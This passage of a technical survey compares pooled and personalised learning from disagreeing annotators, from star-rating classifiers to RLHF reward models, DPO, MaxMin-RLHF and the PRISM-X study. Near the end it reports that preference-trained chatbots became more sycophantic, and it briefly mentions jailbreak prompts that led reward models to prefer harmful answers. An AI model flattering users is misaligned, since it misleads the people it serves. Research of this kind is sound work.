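Here N is the number of training sources, n is the smallest number of labels from any of them, r is the number of dimensions in a source's description, and C measures how flexible the outputs are. Only sources within distance B of the new one count. A larger B raises the first term because it lets in less similar sources, but lowers the second because it leaves more labels to learn from. With the best choice of B, halving the bound takes $2^{r+2}$ times as many labels in total. That is 16 times as many for a description with two dimensions, such as a location, and about 4,000 times for one with ten. Writing style probably takes many dimensions to describe, so a close match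 for a new reviewer may be hard to find.

Zhu and colleagues similarly attribute D3G's accuracy of 71.8% to the method becoming less reliable when there are many sources with few labels each. Here it has to train 1,252 outputs on an average of 196 reviews each. Its accuracy is 0.4 points below that of pooled training, well within the spread of the pooled runs, so the two did about equally well. D3G would also perform about as well as pooled training if it found no useful similarities and gave all the outputs nearly equal weight.

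D3G did much better in its original tests than on the Amazon reviews, where pooled training beat it. One of those tests was to recognise types of buildings and land use in satellite images from 18 Asian countries, with the fixed similarities based on geography. D3G's accuracy in the worst-scoring region was 28.1%, compared with 26.1% for pooled training. Yao and colleagues gave the descriptions to all the competing methods as additional input, so their "pooled" baseline was a form of annotator-informed training.

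The fixed similarities seem to have been important. Without them, D3G's accuracy on the satellite images fell to 21.2%, below the 26.9% it reached by weighting all outputs equally. Reviewers have no obvious equivalent of a map from which to derive such similarities.

### What a small gain can mean

A gain of about one point could mean that reviewers hardly differ in how they rate, or that their other reviews say little about how they differ. Theorem 3 of Zhu and colleagues helps to separate these possibilities. It bounds how much a classifier loses by knowing M instead of the person's exact posterior. Let v(x, d, m) be 1 if the two classifiers give different answers and 0 if they agree, and let $\tilde\gamma(x,d)$ be the margin in person d's own posterior. Then

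$$\mathbb{E}\left[v(X,D,M)\,\tilde\gamma(X,D)\right]\;\leq\;R_{\text{DI}}-R_{\text{full}}\;\leq\;\mathbb{E}\left[v(X,D,M)\right]$$

The bounds have the same form as those in Theorem 1.

Suppose that half of all reviewers are generous and half are strict. When generous reviewers write "Does the job", they give five stars with probability 0.9 and otherwise four. When strict reviewers write the same words, they give four stars with probability 0.8 and otherwise five. The best pooled classifier predicts five stars for this text and has an error rate of 0.45, while a classifier that knows the reviewer's type can achieve 0.15.

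Suppose a model guesses the reviewer's type from their other reviews and is right 60% of the time. If it guesses "generous", the probability of five stars is 0.62, so it answers five stars. If it guesses "strict", the probability is 0.48, so it answers four. Its error is (0.38 + 0.48)/2 = 0.43, only two percentage points lower than with pooling. Of all reviews, 20% are by strict people but get the generous answer, with a margin of 0.6, and another 20% are by generous people but get the strict answer, with a margin of 0.8. The lower bound is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.28, which equals the remaining gap.

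The test accuracies alone can't show how much more a model could gain from knowing each reviewer's type. If 60% of all reviews were like this one and reviewers agreed on the rest, M would add 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, and a model that knew each reviewer's type could gain another 17. If only 4% of reviews were like this one and M revealed the type perfectly, M would again add 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 points, but there would be nothing left to gain.

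The DistilBERT model was 2.8 points more accurate on reviews by people in the training set, even though it had to infer from the text who was writing. This suggests that there is more to gain from seeing a reviewer's labels, but the evidence is only indirect, since the same people may also have written nearly identical reviews more than once.

The wide range of accuracies doesn't settle the matter either. *WILDS* points out that some reviewers' texts may give little indication of their ratings. Even a model that knew such a reviewer's exact posterior would make many errors.

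Each review is rated only by the person who wrote it, so no review has two labels to compare. One reviewer gave five stars to shoes whose colour "fades very quickly", while another gave four to a product that works well but tilts forward slightly. The first reviewer may be more generous, or may just have liked the shoes. Posterior drift must therefore be inferred here, whereas the annotators who rated sentences about old age gave the same text different ratings. Comparing the ratings that different people give to identical short reviews, such as "Works great", would test for drift more directly.

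### Adapting from a few labelled examples

A few labels from a new reviewer should be more informative than unlabelled text, because they show directly how that person judges. Recent studies differ widely in how many labels they use.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, adapt a model that scores a chatbot's answers by how much a person would like them. The score for person i is a weighted sum of a few shared scoring functions:

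$$r_i(x,y)=w_{i1}\,\phi_1(x,y)+\dots+w_{iK}\,\phi_K(x,y)$$

where x is the prompt and y is the answer. A new person starts with shared weights $w_0$, which the model adjusts by one step of size α in the direction that reduces the loss on that person's examples:

$$w_i=w_0-\alpha\,\nabla L_i(w_0)$$

Training optimizes $w_0$ and the scoring functions for accurate predictions after this step, not before it. It also gives more weight to people whose choices remain hard to predict.

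For new people who supplied about three conversations each, the method predicted their preferred answer with 64.9% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for a pooled model. In a second test, on summaries of Reddit posts, each new person supplied 50 labelled pairs, and accuracy rose from 67.8% to 69.0%. These gains are about as small as those from unlabelled reviews, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

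When Cai and colleagues fitted each person's weights independently, without the shared starting point, accuracy in the first test fell to 63.1%, below that of the pooled model. Partial pooling also addresses this problem.

Other studies put a person's labelled examples into a language model's prompt. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) did this for five annotators who judged which human values a text expresses. In the best-performing setup, the average score across annotators rose from 0.24 with one example to 0.32 with five and 0.35 with ten, then fell to 0.33 with fifteen. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning the task in general rather than the person's views.

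*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) gives clearer evidence that models pick up an annotator's habits from examples. One annotator used the label 0 much more often than two others. The models tended to reproduce this habit for that annotator and never predicted 0 for the other two. However, copying how often someone uses a label is easier than learning which texts they apply it to.

At the other extreme, *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains a separate set of small corrections to a language model for each annotator, using hundreds of labelled examples per person. The paper acknowledges that this approach still has trouble with new annotators who have few examples. Choosing the examples well may reduce the number needed. According to *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), Golazizian and colleagues (2024) first learn the general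 pattern of labels and then select a few texts that show how a new annotator departs from it.

*PRISP* (2026) describes an existing task, LaMP-3, in which a model predicts a person's star rating from the text of a review and from their past reviews, including the ratings. *Less Is Personal* (2026) selects which of these past reviews to show the model. The prompt used by Zhu and colleagues includes 20 reviews without their ratings, and adding them would show how much the ratings contribute beyond the text.

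## Preferences between language-model answers: what a pooled reward model ranks first

Like shopping sites, chatbot developers lack labels from most of the people who will use their product. To train a chatbot, a developer typically shows annotators two answers to the same prompt and records which one they prefer. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually pool the choices of many annotators.

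### One score for each answer

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers a and b to a prompt have rewards r(a) and r(b), the probability that a person prefers a is

$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and a difference of 2 raises this to 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

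Here the input X is the prompt with both answers, and the label Y is the preferred answer. If each annotator i has personal rewards $r_i$, posterior drift occurs whenever the difference $r_i(a)-r_i(b)$ varies between annotators. Adding a constant to all of one annotator's rewards doesn't change their choices, so a generous annotator and a strict one with the same tastes make the same choices. Comparisons therefore remove the differences in threshold that affect ratings, but not the differences in taste.

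Suppose 55% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, the other 45% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses the answer they rank higher. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | | 0.45 |

Answer A wins a majority against both B and C. An answer's Borda score is the sum of its shares of wins against the others. B has the highest score, though, because it loses to A only narrowly and always beats C.

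Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by Borda score, so it puts B first. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. The main step is to set the derivative of the training loss to zero. Without regularisation, this gives

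$$\sum_{c \neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(c))}}=\sum_{c \neq a}P(a \succ c)$$

for every answer a. The right side is the Borda score, and the left side is the score that the model predicts. An answer's predicted score rises with its reward, so the answer with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

In the example, the best fit puts B's reward 0.53 above A's and A's reward 0.99 above C's. The model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, although only 45% do. This error comes partly from averaging the two groups' posteriors and partly from the Bradley–Terry model itself, which must fit all three pairs with one score per answer. A pooled classifier that treats each pair separately would choose A over B and get 30% of all choices wrong, compared with 33% for the Bradley–Terry model.

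Real reward models see only a few answers to each prompt and have to generalise between prompts, so the theorem describes them only approximately.

### Which comparisons the developer collects

The ranking also depends on how often each answer appears in the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to unevenly sampled answers, where an answer's score is its chance of beating a randomly sampled alternative. In the example, if A and B are equally common and the annotators' opinions stay the same, the pooled model ranks A first when C makes up less than 10% of the sampled answers and B first when C makes up more.

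Shirali and colleagues looked for such reversals in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using rewards estimated for groups with different political leanings. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking for 306 questions, and the top option for 136 of them. The effect therefore doesn't require contrived preferences, although these are survey answers rather than choices between chatbot responses.

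Annotators can also influence the ranking by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's score falls from 1.45 to 0.90 and C's rises to 1.00. A then ranks first, with its score unchanged at 1.10. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which is well known from elections that use the Borda count.

### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

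Whether B is a worse answer than A depends on how strongly people feel. If both groups value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, the average value is 0.55 for A and 0.725 for B. The groups would make the same choices if the larger group valued A at 1 and B at 0.1, and the smaller group valued B at 1 and A at 0.8, but the averages would then be 0.91 for A and 0.505 for B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. A pooled reward model would score answers higher for leaving the grant out, even though the information matters a great deal to the minority who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank answers by average utility from anonymous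 comparisons. It is possible in special cases, such as when people's utilities vary around the average in the same random way for every answer.

The random errors in the Bradley–Terry model don't solve the problem. Suppose that three equally common types of people compare answers a and b. For one type, a's reward is 4 higher than b's, and for each of the other two it is 1.5 lower. On average, a's reward is 0.33 higher, but the three types choose a with probabilities of 0.98, 0.18 and 0.18, so only 45% of all choices favour it. The first type's strong preference counts for little because a probability can't rise above 1.

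Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same problem. This method trains the chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model, by treating

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

as the reward of answer y. Here π(y) is the probability that the chatbot gives this answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability before training, and β is a constant. Shirali and colleagues show that these implicit rewards also follow the Borda order.

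They then ask how much information about the annotators would help. Merely knowing which choices came from the same person allows a correction. Let m be the average difference in reward between a and b, V the variance of that difference between people, and σ the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula. Then

$$P(a \succ b)\approx\sigma(m)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,V$$

In the example, m = 0.33 and V = 6.7. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term, so it would take an average lead of 0.33 to mean that 58% of choices favour a. With the correction, the formula gives 45%, which matches the actual choices. To estimate V, a second model learns how often particular choices go together from pairs of choices made by the same person. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, but the model has to generalise from different questions.

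If every type labels every pair, a loss function can recover the average reward exactly by using only unanimous pairs. In the example, the probability that all three types choose a is 0.033, and the probability that all three choose b is 0.012. The ratio is e, so the log-odds are 1, the sum of the three reward differences. But more than 95% of the pairs are not unanimous, and this method discards them. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a loss must discard every disagreement if it depends on the answers only through the chatbot's probabilities and finds the best chatbot given unlimited data.

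The unanimous loss was tested on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. However, new labels were drawn for each pair until the three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the data lost by discarding disagreements. Training a reward model for each type and averaging the rewards would avoid this loss of data, but it requires knowing the types and storing several models.

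### How bad the pooled choice can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst possible loss. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that choices follow a Bradley–Terry model in which β multiplies the differences in utility. Distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. When each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

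$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

if there are many possible answers. For β = 5, where a person chooses the better answer 99% of the time if the utilities are 1 and 0, the limit is 2.5.

The proof uses a population whose choices split evenly between any two answers. For β = 5, suppose that 1% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 99% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.004. The few strong preferences cancel out the many weak ones. The average utility is 0.010 for the special answer and 0.004 for each of the others, but nobody can tell from the choices which answer is special.

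A pooled reward model's distortion is at most the square of this limit, or 6.4 for β = 5, if training can move the chatbot to any answer. In practice, developers keep the trained chatbot close to the original, and distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The reward model fits the most frequently compared pairs best, and may be badly wrong about the few answers that the restricted chatbot can give.

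Nash learning from human feedback always stays within the lower limit. It treats choosing answers as a two-player game and looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats more than half the time. In the example with three answers, it would always give A, because A wins both comparisons. Its better guarantee applies to the worst case, however. If each group's utilities for its first, second and third choices are 1, 0.5 and 0, the pooled model's choice of B gives higher average utility.

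Gölz and colleagues note that the leaderboard Chatbot Arena fits the same Bradley–Terry model to its users' votes. The top-ranked chatbot may therefore not have the highest average utility, and the ranking can depend on which chatbots the site compares most often.

### Predicting a range of rewards

Researchers had proposed several remedies by 2024. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of rewards instead of a single number. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and

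$$P(a \succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s suggests that something missing from the input, such as the annotator's identity, affects how people judge the answer.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The difference comes from the annotators' instructions, not their tastes, but a pooled model can't detect a difference from either source. The share of variation in reward that their model attributed to the answers themselves was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the combined data.

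We can also use the distribution to rank answers cautiously, by a low percentile of reward instead of the mean. Suppose that a harmful but helpful answer has a mean reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The refusal ranks higher at the 1st percentile, where its reward is −0.2 and the harmful answer's is −2.7. The researchers applied this rule to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of these prompts. Under the cautious rule, a version of their method that spreads probability over a set of possible rewards did so for 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two points lower than the ordinary model's. The same version preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of the prompts when it ranked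 answers by mean reward, so the improvement came from the cautious rule.

This method can flag contested answers, but it doesn't show who would prefer which answer. It also treats the variation in two answers' rewards as independent, so it can't represent that the people who like A best also put C last.

### Inferring a person's type from a few choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, predict each person's rewards from a few of their earlier choices. Their method works as follows:

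1. A language model turns each pair of answers that the person has compared into numbers.
2. An encoder combines these numbers with the person's choices and outputs a normal distribution over a vector z, which represents the person's type.
3. The reward model receives a new answer together with a z drawn from this distribution.

Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\left[\log P(y \mid a,b,z)\right]-D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

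where q(z) is the encoder's output, y is the person's choice on a new pair, and p(z) is a fixed prior distribution. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps q(z) close to the prior unless the person's choices justify moving away, which is a form of partial pooling.

The table shows how often reward models based on GPT-2 predicted simulated users' choices correctly.

| Data | Pooled | Range of rewards | Inferred type |
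|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, only pairs on which users disagree | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Chatbot answers, two types of user | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Chatbot answers, four types of user | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

Each simulated user in the chatbot data cares about one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and the researchers removed the pairs on which all users agreed. If two equally common types of user disagree about every pair, no pooled model can exceed 50% accuracy. The gains therefore show that the encoder can identify a user's type, but they don't measure how much it would help with real people. Cai and colleagues' method gained only about one point with real people.

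In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues also chose the questions that would reveal most about z. The robot then performed as well with half as many questions.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a single chatbot to serve every group of annotators tolerably well. They begin with several reward models and assign each annotator to the one that makes that person's choices most probable. They then train each reward model on its annotators' choices, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. While training the chatbot, they repeatedly find the group with the lowest expected reward and adjust the chatbot to raise that group's reward.

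The researchers first showed how a single reward model treats a minority. They had GPT-4 simulate two groups of users and varied the groups' sizes.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 10:1, predicting the opposite of the reward model's choice would have served the minority better.

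They then compared chatbots on three sets of simulated preferences, with GPT-4 judging which of two answers suited each group. A chatbot trained with a single reward model on 10:1 data beat the original chatbot in about 45% of the minority's comparisons on all three sets. The max-min chatbot won between 56% and 60%, and did slightly better for the majority too. The test used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about seven points. The max-min chatbot was also trained on equally large groups, which favors it in the comparison with the chatbot trained on 10:1 data. Its advantage for the same groups was between two and eight points over a chatbot trained with a single reward model on equally large groups.

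Serving both groups is easier if they care about different things. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, so a short positive review could satisfy both groups. When two groups want opposite things, max-min training can only produce a compromise, as GroupDRO does.

Shirali and colleagues' deeper objection is that choices don't show which group is worst off. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 for the larger group in the earlier example and 0, 2 and 1 for the smaller one. The max-min answer is B, whose lowest reward is 1. Adding 10 to all of the smaller group's rewards leaves every choice unchanged, but the larger group now has the lower reward for every answer, so the max-min answer becomes A. A weighted average of the groups' rewards avoids this problem because the constant raises every answer's average equally.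 Developers can fix a common zero point for all groups, such as the reward of the original chatbot's answers, but the choices don't justify any particular one.

### Datasets that record who chose what

Testing these methods on real people requires data that link choices to individuals. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed profile. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, wrote their own prompts and rated up to four answers from different language models. Two people rarely judged the same answers, so their choices can differ because of their prompts as well as their tastes.

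In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released Community Alignment, a larger dataset with annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
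| Prompts with at least ten annotators | None | 2,582 |

Zhang and colleagues also argue that most preference data hide disagreement because the candidate answers are too similar. They asked 15,000 people in the same five countries to choose between answers written to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

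If all four candidate answers are secular, a religious annotator and a secular one may choose the same answer, in which case the data will show no drift between them. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. Models fine-tuned on such sets could learn to favour any of the values tested, whereas those trained on ordinary samples hardly changed. A language model chose the preferred answers in this experiment, so the results show what models can learn from the data, but not how well the method predicts real people's choices.

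It is still unclear how much of the disagreement comes from stable differences in taste. The 2,582 shared prompts in Community Alignment can be used to measure how often different people disagree, but separating stable tastes from slips requires repeated choices by the same person. The closest evidence comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later. In a single session, each participant talked to four chatbots, then ranked the conversations and rated them from 0 to 100. The top-ranked chatbot was also the top-rated one only 68.8% of the time. Yet 92% of participants agreed that their own description of how they wanted chatbots to behave, written two years earlier, still applied. People's general wishes thus seem much more stable than their individual choices.

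### Personalised chatbots and the people they imitate

*PRISM-X* mainly tested whether people prefer a chatbot trained on their own choices. It compared four chatbots based on Llama models. One was unmodified, one received a description of the participant in its prompt, and one was trained by DPO on everyone's choices. The fourth was trained on the same choices together with a learned embedding for each participant, built from components that all participants share. Participants didn't know which chatbot was which.

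| Chatbot | Preferred after the first answer | Rating compared with unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 22.0% | |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained with personal embeddings | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Pooled training achieved three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. The remaining 1.5 points were statistically significant, but after a full conversation, participants did not rank either trained chatbot first significantly more often than the other.

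This small gain doesn't show that people have nearly the same tastes, because the embeddings came from only a few choices per person, and Zhang and colleagues found that the answers people chose between were too similar to reveal differences in values. The gain might be larger with data such as Community Alignment, which has more choices per person and more varied answers.

Simulated users would be a poor substitute for this experiment. When GPT-4o played each participant and read the same conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It did roughly recover the order of the four chatbots. Simulations may therefore be adequate for comparing methods across a population, but they are weak evidence that a method has captured one person's tastes, which is what Poddar and colleagues used them to test.

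The case for personalisation is strongest when a pooled model predicts a minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss, as with Chakraborty and colleagues' simulated minority. A chatbot that knows a person's type can give A to people who like A and B to people who like B, so nobody has to accept a compromise.

The main worry is that people reward flattery. On ten-point scales, the trained chatbots in *PRISM-X* scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for behaving like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. The increases in both traits are averages over the pooled and personalised chatbots, so they come from preference training in general and are not specific to personalisation. A personalised chatbot could still make the problem worse by learning which kind of flattery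 works on each person, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

Shirali and colleagues mention cases where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Developers then have to decide whose judgments should count, as moderators do when choosing a jury. They face the same question with new users, even if the chatbot will later adapt to them. The personalised chatbot in *PRISM-X* uses a generic embedding trained on everyone's choices for new users, so they start with a pooled model's preferences.
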